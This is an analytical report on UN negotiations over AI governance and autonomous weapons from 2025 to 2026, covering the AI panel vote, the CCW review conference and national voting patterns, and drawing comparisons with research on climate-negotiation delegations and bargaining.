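In February, the co-facilitators proposed a secretariat within the United Nations for the panel and another for the Dialogue. From June onwards, the drafts instead asked the Secretary-General to arrange support from existing resources. The drafts do not show who proposed this wording. The United States, which pays the largest share of the UN's regular budget, had an interest in it, but so did other large contributors.

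The Group got less of what it wanted in the dispute over the Dialogue's outcome. An Assembly resolution on AI governance would have been non-binding, but governments would have negotiated each sentence and citizens could have quoted it against them. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the idea as contentious. The co-facilitators replaced the resolution first with a declaration and then with consultations on "common understandings". These will feed into a review of the Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

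Governments that wanted a weaker outcome therefore prevailed on this point. The Group said its flexibility did not extend to its core priorities, but it accepted much less than a clear outcome for the Dialogue. Either the Group never considered this demand essential, or its members decided that rejecting the whole resolution would be worse. The resolution also leaves open whether the two bodies will continue, providing only that the Assembly may decide this during the same review.

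### Why the resolution passed without a vote

The General Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, though any member could have requested one. That same morning, the United States requested a vote on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. That resolution passed 114 to 1, with the United States opposed and 19 countries abstaining. The United Nations' summary of the meeting includes no American remarks on the AI resolution.

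Trump was already president in August, and his government had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement six months earlier. If its delegation had instructions to oppose any United Nations body on AI, that was the obvious time to call for a vote. The government may have considered the text harmless once negotiators had removed the plan for a resolution on AI governance, or it may have paid little attention until somebody had to name the panel's members.

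### The vote on the panel's members

On 12 February 2026, the United States called for a vote on the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

| Vote | States | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
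| Against | United States | The panel and the Dialogue exceed the United Nations' mandate, and the selection lacked transparency |
| Against | Paraguay | None recorded |
| Abstained | Ukraine | Objection to an expert nominated by Russia |
| Abstained | Tunisia | None recorded |

The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to Newsday (2026), she also said that the United States would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel can only summarise research and has no authority over AI, so this second objection was to what the panel might lead to.

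Her separate complaint was that the selection lacked transparency. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he had chosen the 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates after three United Nations bodies had reviewed them. Two of the experts are American and two are Chinese, the most the resolution allows. A more open selection might have answered the complaint about transparency, but it could not have satisfied a government that thinks the United Nations should have no role in AI governance.

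Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation. It claimed that he had close links to Russian institutions, including a management position at a large state-owned bank. The resolution requires candidates to disclose such interests but does not disqualify anyone who has them. Members voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could object to one name by abstaining, without voting against the other 39.

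The votes also show that a state can speak through a bloc without voting with it. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 as its new chair, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Two members of the Group, Paraguay and Tunisia, did not support the list: Paraguay voted against it and Tunisia abstained. Cyprus welcomed the panel for the European Union and 15 other countries, including Ukraine. A coordinator's promise to other delegations is therefore less reliable than it sounds, because the bloc's members can vote differently.

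Britain made the same choice as the United States at all four AI summits, but it did not join the American vote against the panel. Its representative asked the panel to publish rules for how it would use evidence and handle disagreements. A wish to stay close to Washington may have shaped British AI policy at other times, but it did not lead Britain to vote with the United States here, even though the American government had strongly objected in public.

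Of the 193 members, 72 recorded no vote. At least a dozen of these must have been in the Group of 77, because it has 134 members and only 117 states voted in favour. Some missions may have had nobody free to attend or no instructions, and others may have wanted to avoid annoying the United States. A state can also lose its vote if it owes the United Nations two years' contributions. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring their debts below this limit.

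The United States could not stop the panel by refusing to support it. The Assembly needed only a majority to appoint the panel, and American scientists could join in a personal capacity without their government's support. The United States had won concessions in the Council of Europe talks because its signature was valuable, but it won none in February 2026 with an equally firm position.

### The first Dialogue in Geneva

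The co-chairs of the first Dialogue were again ambassadors to the United Nations, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary, so two small states have considerable influence over what the meeting appears to have concluded.

Governments and other groups could contribute before the meeting through regional and online consultations that began in January 2026. They sent more than 1,500 written submissions, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Governments were the only type of contributor to rank capacity-building first, while most other types ranked safety first. This fits the Group of 77's priorities, but the ranking combines all the governments that replied, so it does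 not show what any one of them wanted.

The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, and sources disagree on how many people attended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) gives more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 people from over 170 countries. The co-chairs cited 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Two other large technology meetings took place in Geneva that week, so some counts may include people who came mainly for those.

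These totals don't include the size of each delegation, so they can't establish whether poorer states sent fewer people. They give some idea of who came from capitals. If each minister represented a different country, roughly 100 of the 163 delegations had no minister. The United Arab Emirates sent Omar Sultan Al Olama, its minister for AI, according to Zawya's *On behalf of the UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates*. Few members of the Group of 77 have a minister for AI.

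Diplomats based in New York did more of the work at the General Assembly. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, explained her country's vote in February. When the panel's co-chairs answered questions there in June, a member of the EU's New York delegation spoke for the Union, according to EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026). This suits small states in one respect, since nearly all have a mission in New York, while a few have none in Geneva.

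Poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to send specialists to Geneva. The co-facilitators' first outline had called for "active measures" to help developing countries take part in the Dialogue. The final resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to pay for travel and asks that these contributions be public, but it sets no amount and requires nobody to give. Publicity may discourage donors from using travel money to win support, but it does not help delegates without a sponsor.

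Even if their travel were paid for, many governments would have few experts to send. The co-chairs' summary listed skills and institutional capacity among the gaps that affect which countries can govern AI, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel could help, because a diplomat whose government has no AI specialists could consult its yearly report instead of relying on a larger country's claims.

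The next Dialogue will demand more of the missions than the first did. It will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are expected to work towards the "common understandings" that the resolution calls for, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). At the first Dialogue, in Geneva, ministers could simply give a prepared speech, but governments will now have to agree on wording over months of consultations. The Group of 77 will again need a coordinator who can find out what its members will accept.

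## Talks on autonomous weapons

The United Nations' new AI panel is not allowed to study military uses of AI, so governments discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks in Geneva, where a single objection can stop a decision. Almost all of them also vote on the subject each year at the General Assembly in New York. These votes allow a comparison between states that build these weapons and states that don't, and between democracies and autocracies, on a much larger scale than the other AI talks do.

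Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. The operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone whose pilot chooses each target by remote control is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. Armed forces must already follow the laws of war when they use autonomous weapons, for example by distinguishing civilians from combatants. Governments disagree about whether to also adopt a binding treaty that would ban some of these weapons and restrict others.

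### The expert group and its mandate

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Any party can attend, and the delegates speak for their governments rather than as independent experts.

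The group has its own mandate, separate from the instructions each delegation receives from its capital. In November 2023, the parties agreed on the group's mandate for 2024 to 2026, according to the CCW's *Final report* (2025). They asked the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, as Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* explains. Elements are parts from which states could later build an agreement, such as a definition or a prohibition. The instrument could be a binding protocol or only a political declaration.

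Because the group's mandate left open whether its text would be binding, delegations with incompatible instructions could work on the same draft. A delegation that had to refuse any binding treaty could still accept a paragraph on human control. It could also object that a proposal went beyond the mandate, without revealing whether its government would ever accept a treaty.

The group's chair, the Dutch disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called progress urgent as the final year of talks began in March 2026, according to Le Poidevin (2026). In one week that month, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of his draft rose from over 40 to over 70. A group of African states was among those that joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Citizen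 Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Her coalition wants a treaty, so this is an opponent's account.

### How one state can block a treaty

Under the consensus rule, the parties adopt a decision only if none of them objects. Human Rights Watch (2024), which helped found Stop Killer Robots, names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have repeatedly used this rule to block treaty negotiations.

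In Putnam's terms, a decision must fall within the win-sets of all 128 parties. Suppose a scale runs from 0 (no new rules) to 100 (a binding ban on all autonomous weapons). If 127 parties would accept anything from 50 up and one would accept nothing above 20, no point on the scale is acceptable to all of them. The parties can still agree on a text that leaves its position on the scale unspecified, which is roughly what they did in 2023.

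Consensus also makes it easier to refuse. In the Council of Europe talks, the American threat not to sign worked because other governments wanted the signature. In Geneva, a party can block a treaty even if no other government cares whether it signs. The existing law then stays in place, which a state that builds autonomous weapons may prefer anyway. The consensus rule also makes red lines harder to count, because if five governments oppose a proposal and one of them objects first, the other four can stay silent.

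Supporters of a treaty turned to the General Assembly because it decides by majority, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. They could also use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties have a conference called to consider a new protocol. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). That is one more than the 65 needed for a majority of the convention's 128 parties. However, some of these governments may not want to force a conference on Russia and the United States.

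States could also write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Supporters of new rules therefore have to choose between a strong text that the main military powers would probably ignore and a weaker one that those powers might accept.

### The November 2026 review conference

The parties review the convention about every five years, and their seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

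The conference ended early on 21 November without authorising one. Instead, the parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument, which could still be a binding protocol, and to recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, because the group may now work on a whole instrument and must address its legal status. The group decides by consensus, so any party can still block a recommendation that the text be binding.

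Much of the dispute was about the verb in the mandate. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, told reporters that some delegations refused to let it say "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Delegates may do much the same work under either word. But a government that agrees to negotiate a treaty has more or less accepted that there should be one, whereas agreeing to develop an instrument leaves it free to insist on a declaration instead.

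Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, but Thöni did not name the delegations that had objected to the verb. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia for obstructing the talks. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing the Guardian, also reports that Russia drew out the negotiations, but says only that the United States did not support binding rules. These reports are good evidence that both governments firmly favoured weaker rules. It is less clear whether the United States would have blocked the seven countries' proposal alone, because Russia's opposition meant it never had to.

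The seven countries took an ambitious but not hardline position at the conference. They wanted the strictest outcome, but gave up their demand for immediate negotiations when the alternative was no agreement.

The American delegation could oppose binding rules in Geneva without contradicting the pledge on military AI that Bessent reported from Shenzhen the same week. That pledge isn't a treaty and may cover only the launch of major operations, not each target a weapon selects.

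### Who sits on the delegations

Many of the delegations are led by disarmament ambassadors, diplomats in Geneva who usually also cover nuclear and other arms talks. The expert group's chairs have often held this post, including Amandeep Singh Gill of India, who chaired its first sessions in 2017 and 2018, and Flávio Damico of Brazil, who chaired it in 2022 and 2023. India has resisted a treaty while Brazil has promoted one, so the type of diplomat who leads a delegation seems to be a poor guide to its position.

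The rest of the delegation varies more. State Department lawyers have often led the American team, which has also included lawyers and policy officials from the Defense Department. Military lawyers are useful because much of the discussion is about how the laws of war apply, for example whether a commander must limit the area in which a weapon can search for targets. A small foreign ministry may send only its diplomat in Geneva, who has to consult the defence ministry from a distance.

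Attendance lists showing more defence officials in the delegations of the United States, Russia, India and Israel than in those of Austria, Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand would be weak evidence that these officials make a country's position harder. A government that builds autonomous weapons has good reason to send people who understand them, whatever it wants from the talks. Comparing two governments that both develop the weapons but vote differently, such as Israel and Britain, would be more informative. Even that comparison could miss a defence ministry's influence, because the ministry can write a delegation's instructions without sending anyone to Geneva.

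### National positions

The table shows how seven countries voted on the General Assembly's yearly resolution on autonomous weapons. The 2023 and 2025 votes are from the First Committee, where all members first vote on disarmament texts, and the 2024 votes are from the full Assembly.

| Country | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Position on a binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | For | Against | Opposed |
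| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Opposed |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Supports a ban on a narrow class of weapons |
| India | Against | Abstained | For | Has called a treaty premature |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Opposed |
| Austria | For | For | For | Proposed negotiations in 2026 |
| Brazil | For | For | For | Proposed negotiations in 2026 |

Russia has been the most consistent opponent. It argues that existing law is sufficient and that any discussion belongs in the expert group, where it can block a decision.

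The United States changed its vote on autonomous weapons resolutions more than it changed its policy. The Biden administration, like the Trump administration, opposed a binding treaty, but it voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, which did not require one. According to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, American diplomats objected to any parallel process that would undermine the expert group. Under Trump, the United States voted against the 2025 resolution, as did Israel, which had previously abstained.

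India moved the other way under the same prime minister, voting against the resolution in 2023 and for it in 2025. The wording may explain the change. In 2024, the Assembly set up extra talks in New York that weren't bound by the consensus rule. The 2025 text asked the expert group in Geneva, the forum India prefers, to complete its work. India's vote therefore doesn't show that it now wants a treaty.

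China's position is the easiest to misread because it defines the weapons narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it described the weapons that concerned it as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A swarm of armed drones that chose its own targets would not fit this description if a commander could recall it. Few armed forces would want a weapon that nobody could stop, so China could support a ban on them and give up very little. It has also spoken of banning their use, which would leave it free to develop them.

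Austria introduced the first resolution in 2023 and has pressed for a treaty ever since. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained at the review conference that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, WFTV reports.

### The General Assembly votes

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request in the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
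| General Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Same |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York in 2025 |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Same |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the expert group's elements, with a view to negotiations |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Same |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Negotiation of an instrument |

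The 2024 Assembly figures come from the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the 2025 figures from its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the 2026 figure from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The vote totals do not measure support for a treaty, because the text changed each year. By the end of 2023, more than 100 countries considered a treaty necessary, urgent and achievable, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), while 164 had supported that year's resolution in committee. Dozens of governments, including that of the United States, therefore voted for the resolution without joining the call for a treaty. The 2026 result is better evidence of support for negotiations, because that year's resolution called for them. The same proposal failed in Geneva a month later, mainly because the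 expert group's parent convention requires consensus and the General Assembly does not.

### Military interest or regime type

Testing what distinguishes the states that withheld support requires a list of countries developing autonomous weapons and a measure of democracy. Human Rights Watch names China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as heavy investors in these weapons, and WFTV's report adds Russia and the United States. The measure of democracy is the 2025 edition of Freedom House's *Freedom in the World*, which rates countries as Free, Partly Free or Not Free based on political rights and civil liberties. The table treats Free countries as democracies and Not Free countries as autocracies. The names for 2025 come from the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

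| States that voted against or abstained | General Assembly, 2024 | First Committee, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 6: Estonia, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania | 4: Argentina, Israel, Poland, United States |
| Partly Free | 3: Fiji, India, Ukraine | None |
| Autocracies | 9: Belarus, China, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye | 9: Belarus, Burundi, China, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
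| Listed developers | 6: China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia, Türkiye | 6: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Türkiye, United States |
| Others | 12 | 7 |

In each vote, six of the seven countries on the list of developers withheld support, compared with about 15 percent of the world's roughly 60 autocracies. Withholding support therefore seems more closely linked to being a developer than to regime type. Among the countries that withheld support, autocracies outnumber democracies in both years and developers are a minority, but there are far fewer developers than autocracies to begin with.

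Military interest fits the 2025 votes better than regime type does. All four autocracies on the list of developers withheld support, as did both democracies on it, Israel and the United States. Among countries not on the list, 5 of about 55 autocracies and 2 of about 83 democracies withheld support. Putnam's theory would also predict this pattern, because governments that already have the weapons lose least if there is no agreement.

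However, the result depends heavily on which countries are listed. Human Rights Watch picked its five countries from among those that had not supported the 2023 resolution, so it is unsurprising that they often withhold support later. Australia, Britain and South Korea also develop autonomous military systems, and all three voted for the resolutions in 2024 and 2025. If they were added, only two of five democratic developers would have withheld support in 2025, compared with all four autocratic ones, and regime type would matter a good deal among developers. A fair test would need a list drawn up without looking at the votes.

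Alliances and security threats explain several votes that neither factor explains. Of the 12 countries outside the list that withheld support in 2024, six were Ukraine and five NATO members that border Russia, Belarus or Ukraine. They may have wanted to keep every possible weapon for use against a Russian attack. Four others (Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria) were friendly to Russia. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania then supported the 2025 resolution, although their neighbours and kind of government had not changed. Ukraine recorded no vote in 2025, and LB.ua counts it among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol in 2026. The line between developers and other countries is also doubtful in Ukraine's case, because its army has strong reasons to build drones that can find targets when Russia jams their signals.

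Alliances did not decide every vote. In 2025, Britain voted for the resolution although the United States voted against it, and three months later Britain also supported the United Nations' AI panel.

The American vote in 2025 may also have had little to do with autonomous weapons. At the same session, 168 states supported a text on the report of the United Nations Disarmament Commission, and only the United States voted against it. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Poland and Türkiye abstained on autonomous weapons but co-sponsored the broader resolution, which China also voted for. These three countries therefore seem to object to rules on the weapons, while the Trump administration was resisting United Nations texts much more widely. American weapons programmes had not changed enough in a year to explain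 the switch in the American vote, so the change of president is the more likely cause.

Only 13 states withheld support in 2025, so a few such cases can change the result. If Argentina and Poland had voted for the resolution, no democracy outside the list of developers would have withheld support. China is also hard to classify. Its abstention places it among the states that withheld support, but its stated policy would place it among those that want a ban. The right label depends on how the treaty defines an autonomous weapon, and the expert group has until 2028 to agree on a definition.

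## What studies of climate and trade negotiations find

Researchers have far more evidence on climate negotiations than on AI talks. Nearly every country has attended yearly climate conferences since 1995, many governments put their demands in writing, and the United Nations publishes the names of their delegates. Trade researchers can also study decades of agreements between pairs of countries.

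### Which countries take hard positions

In the two years before the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, governments sent the United Nations more than 1,600 pages of written proposals. Bailer and Weiler (2014), in *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations*, coded these proposals to find out what predicts a country's position on how much developed countries should cut their emissions by 2020 and on whether they should have to pay for cuts in poorer countries.

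The measure rates a position as less cooperative the further it lies from the median of all countries' positions, whether the country wants stricter or weaker rules. The median demand was for a cut of 42.5 percent. Russia wanted 25 percent, 17.5 points from the median, and Bolivia wanted 49 percent, 6.5 points from it. But the measure records only what a government asked for, and whether its position is hardline depends on what it would refuse. A country may open with an extreme demand and settle for much less, or ask for the median and reject everything else.

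The table gives the main estimates, which hold the other characteristics constant. They cover 110 to 134 countries, depending on the available data.

| Characteristic | Position on emission cuts | Position on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Size of economy | 6.0 points from the median for the largest, 2.4 for the smallest | Larger economies further away |
| Democracy | No detectable effect | About 7 percent closer for each step on a 13-point scale |
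| Vulnerability to climate change | No detectable effect | About 23 percent closer for each point on the index |
| Share of the economy from oil, gas and coal | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Developed or developing | 8.9 points away if developed, 2.8 if developing | 4.9 points away if developed, 12.8 if developing |

Bailer and Weiler explain the results for democracies by arguing that these governments resist emission cuts, which hurt companies at home, and offer money as compensation. A delegate from Botswana similarly told them that rich countries would withhold voluntary funds from anyone who disagreed with them on emission targets.

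The role of industry pressure in this explanation is an interpretation, because the study's measure of industry's strength predicted nothing. Industry may still have mattered, since the measure captures how much of the economy comes from fossil fuels, not how hard companies lobbied, and it leaves out carmakers and other heavy users of fuel. Almost every developed country in the study was also a democracy, with Russia the main exception, so the effects of wealth and democracy are hard to separate. The sample of 134 countries is also less informative than its size suggests, because many countries have the same score. If a country had made no proposal of its own, the coders gave it the position of its negotiating group.

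To check the coding, Bailer and Weiler asked delegates from 56 countries to state their governments' positions. The answers matched the written proposals closely on emission cuts (a correlation of 0.92) and less closely on payments (0.69). This supports the coding, but a delegate with secret instructions would probably have repeated the official position in an interview.

Bailer (2012), in *Strategy in the climate change negotiations*, used interviews with 58 delegations that attended Copenhagen to study which governments use hard bargaining tactics. Economically powerful states were more likely to use them. Democracies used fewer than other states of similar economic power, but lobbying by either polluting industries or environmental groups could push them towards harder tactics.

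Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, describes how such interviews measure tactics. Negotiators rated how often they used each of ten tactics, from 1 (never) to 9 (very often). Seven counted as hard, including threats, direct criticism and hiding one's real objectives. A weakness of this method is that negotiators rated themselves. Diplomats who hide their objectives have little reason to admit it, and those from democracies may report fewer threats than they make if they are more embarrassed by them.

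Democracies look more cooperative when judged by what they promise. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, Bättig and Bernauer studied 185 countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that democracy raised political commitment to limiting climate change. They did not find as clear an effect on emissions. This is a reason not to treat a government's signature on an AI summit declaration as evidence of what it will require of its companies.

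"Industry" may be too broad a category to predict much. Genovese (2014) argues that lobbying groups' influence depends on whether they stand to benefit domestically or internationally, and on the political regime. An average across all industries could hide two strong effects that cancel out. The American debate over chip exports to China is similar, since a company that sells chips and one that competes with Chinese models may want opposite policies.

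A country's position can also change while its industries stay much the same. Andonova and Alexieva (2012), in *Continuity and change in Russia's climate negotiations position and strategy*, attribute Russia's more active approach at the Copenhagen climate summit partly to bureaucratic politics and a change in its elite. Few Russians cared much about climate change, so the government had some freedom to choose its position. This is a single case, but many governments probably have similar freedom on AI treaties, which few voters follow closely.

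Governments can be firm on an expensive issue and generous on a cheaper one, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI talks. A country with large AI developers might refuse obligations on companies but offer poorer countries training or computing power. The 2025 UN talks fit this pattern only partly, because developing countries won detailed wording on capacity-building but no money.

The statistical method carries over less well to AI talks. Every economy produces emissions, so researchers can compare large and small emitters across more than a hundred countries. Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so a variable for "home to a leading developer" would mostly identify those two countries. No regression could separate the effects of their AI industries from those of their military power or their rivalry. Countries' positions on AI also change quickly. Bailer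 and Weiler could reasonably average a country's proposals over two years, but an average of Britain's decisions at the last three AI summits would hide two reversals.

### Who governments send

Climate delegations come mostly from environment ministries, followed by foreign ministries. Skovgaard and Gallant (2015), in *National Delegations to UNFCCC Conferences of the Parties*, counted the ministries in the delegations of 12 countries at five conferences between 1995 and 2013. The delegations grew, but each ministry's share stayed fairly constant. The exception was that ministries with a smaller stake sent more people to decisive meetings such as Copenhagen. China and the United States were outliers, with the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body, dominating the Chinese delegations and the State Department dominating the American ones.

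The study describes who attended but does not measure how firmly countries bargained, so it cannot show that a ministry made any country firmer. The American case gives some reason for caution about that idea. The State Department dominated delegations under both Bill Clinton, who signed the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, and George W. Bush, who rejected it. The department could still have affected details, but its dominance does not explain the change in policy.

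More researchers have studied the size of delegations, which is easier to measure. At the Paris conference in 2015, Canada had 287 delegates and Eritrea had three. Kaya and Schofield (2020), in *Which Countries Send More Delegates to Climate Change Conferences?*, analysed 4,011 observations, each of one country at one conference between 1995 and 2015. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, sent delegations about 50 percent larger than those of otherwise similar countries. Delegations were about 3 percent smaller for every thousand miles between the capital and the conference. Vulnerability to climate change, the government's ideology and the existence of an environment ministry had no clear effect.

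Countries with higher emissions per person also sent larger delegations, but the effect is much smaller than Kaya and Schofield claim. They write that a 1 percent rise in emissions per person increases a delegation by about 6.7 percent. Their model uses logarithms of both quantities, so the coefficient of 0.067 means an increase of 0.067 percent. Doubling emissions per person would add about 5 percent, or 5 people to a delegation of 100.

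The link between emissions and delegation size was stronger in democracies, which Kaya and Schofield take as a sign of lobbying by polluting industries. This is plausible, but their data don't measure lobbying directly. Democracies with high emissions might send more people for other reasons, for example because more of their ministries have to carry out the agreement.

Whether a larger delegation gets a better result is another question, and Weiler's study gives a fairly discouraging answer. He compared what 58 countries wanted on eight issues with the agreements reached in Cancún in December 2010, which gave him 382 observations. He scored success on each issue as follows:

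Success = 100 × (1 − distance between position and outcome ÷ greatest possible distance)

Weiler scored each country by how close its position was to the outcome. If the position was 20 points away and the greatest possible distance was 80, the country scored 75. The largest economies scored over 30 points higher than the smallest, other things being equal. Larger delegations seemed to do better when Weiler left out the size of the economy, but only because rich countries can afford them. Once he took it into account, delegation size made no detectable difference. A government that doubled its AI delegation would have little reason to expect better terms, though it might follow the talks more easily.

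Delegation size is also a poor sign of what a government wants. Under President Trump, the United States sent 48 people to the 2018 climate conference and 78 to the next one, just after it began formally leaving the Paris Agreement, according to climatechange.ie's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP25?*. In November 2025, when Trump was again president and again withdrawing from the agreement, the United States sent no delegation for the first time, according to Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?* (2025).

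Delegation size matters for small countries mainly because climate conferences hold many meetings at once. More than half of all countries have sent 15 or fewer delegates to at least one conference since 2015, according to *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*. AI talks have had fewer parallel meetings so far, so having a small team is less of a disadvantage. But small teams often lack someone who understands how developers test models, and sending more diplomats would not fix that.

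### Industry representatives

Some governments include people from companies, universities or campaign groups in their delegations. This could mean that an industry has captured the government's position. It could also mean that the country is small or poor and uses outsiders to fill seats that it cannot fill with officials, an explanation that Klock and Castro (2022) consider in their study of climate delegations from 1995 to 2019. The presence of a company employee on a small state's delegation may therefore reflect the state's budget more than its policy.

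Interest groups' absence from talks is just as hard to interpret. Bailer and Weiler cite earlier research by Peter Newell finding that these groups influence governments more easily by lobbying at home than by intervening in international talks. The Council of Europe treaty talks are consistent with this finding. Most large American technology companies skipped the last session, although the Secretary of State had received a letter opposing binding rules for industry.

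Private ownership probably makes this problem worse for AI. In many oil-exporting countries, the state owns the main oil company, so officials can find out what an agreement would cost it. But governments depend on AI developers to tell them what their models can do and what a safety test would cost. A developer that dislikes a proposed requirement has a reason to exaggerate the cost, and few officials could check. The developer would then influence the government's instructions, which are secret, and the list of delegates would not show it.

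### Delegations chosen to fit a position

Even a strong correlation between the ministry that leads a delegation and the position the delegation takes would not show that the ministry caused the position, because governments choose which ministry leads. A president who already intends to refuse a treaty on autonomous weapons may give the defence ministry the lead because it will refuse willingly.

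Suppose 100 governments decide their positions before they appoint anyone. Fifty intend to be firm, and 40 of these put the defence ministry in charge. The other 50 intend to be flexible, and only 10 of them choose the defence ministry.

| Lead ministry | Firm governments | Flexible governments | Share that are firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 40 | 10 | 80 percent |
| Another ministry | 10 | 40 | 20 percent |

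In the example, the choice of ministry had no effect on any government's position. If all 100 had chosen the foreign ministry, 50 would still have been firm. But a researcher who saw only the delegations and their positions would find that those led by defence ministries were four times as likely as the others to be firm.

Controlling for wealth, democracy and industry would not solve this problem, because it comes from an intention that nobody recorded. Controlling for a country's earlier position might help, but it could also hide a real effect. For example, if the defence ministry leads the delegation because it wrote the national policy years ago, the earlier position already reflects its influence.

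A better test would use cases where responsibility moved between ministries for reasons unrelated to the talks. Governments sometimes merge departments to save money, or move a subject to another ministry to satisfy a coalition partner. If countries took firmer positions after such changes and similar countries without them did not, the ministry would be a likely cause. AI policy has moved between ministries often enough for a few comparisons, but usually because governments wanted a different AI policy. Leaked negotiating instructions from before and after a move would be more convincing than a statistical correction for that motive.

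### Whether constraints at home help a negotiator

Schelling conjectured that a negotiator can gain from having little freedom to concede. His original example, quoted by the political scientist Humphreys, was an executive bound by a law that Congress evidently would not reconvene in time to change. Later researchers have used mathematical models to find out when the conjecture holds.

Schelling's prediction that domestic constraints help a negotiator mostly holds when both sides are constrained, as long as one is constrained much more than the other. In the model in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, a negotiator with a high constraint gets a better deal against one with a low or medium constraint than if neither were constrained. When the sides lack information about each other, however, the result can be the exact opposite of what Schelling predicted.

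The earlier example of Countries A and B illustrates why information matters, though it is much simpler than that model. A wants strict rules and values a treaty by how many points it scores above 40 on the scale. B's government would accept anything up to 70, but its legislature may reject anything above 50. A makes one final offer without knowing whether the legislature's limit is real.

If A offers 50, B accepts in either case, and A gains 10. If A offers 70, it gains 30 when the limit is a bluff and nothing when it is real. Offering 70 therefore has the higher expected gain for A if the chance of a bluff is above one third (10/30). If A thinks the chance is one half, it offers 70, for an expected gain of 15. If the limit is real, the legislature then rejects the treaty and B gets nothing. The limit would have won B a treaty at 50 if A had been able to verify it.

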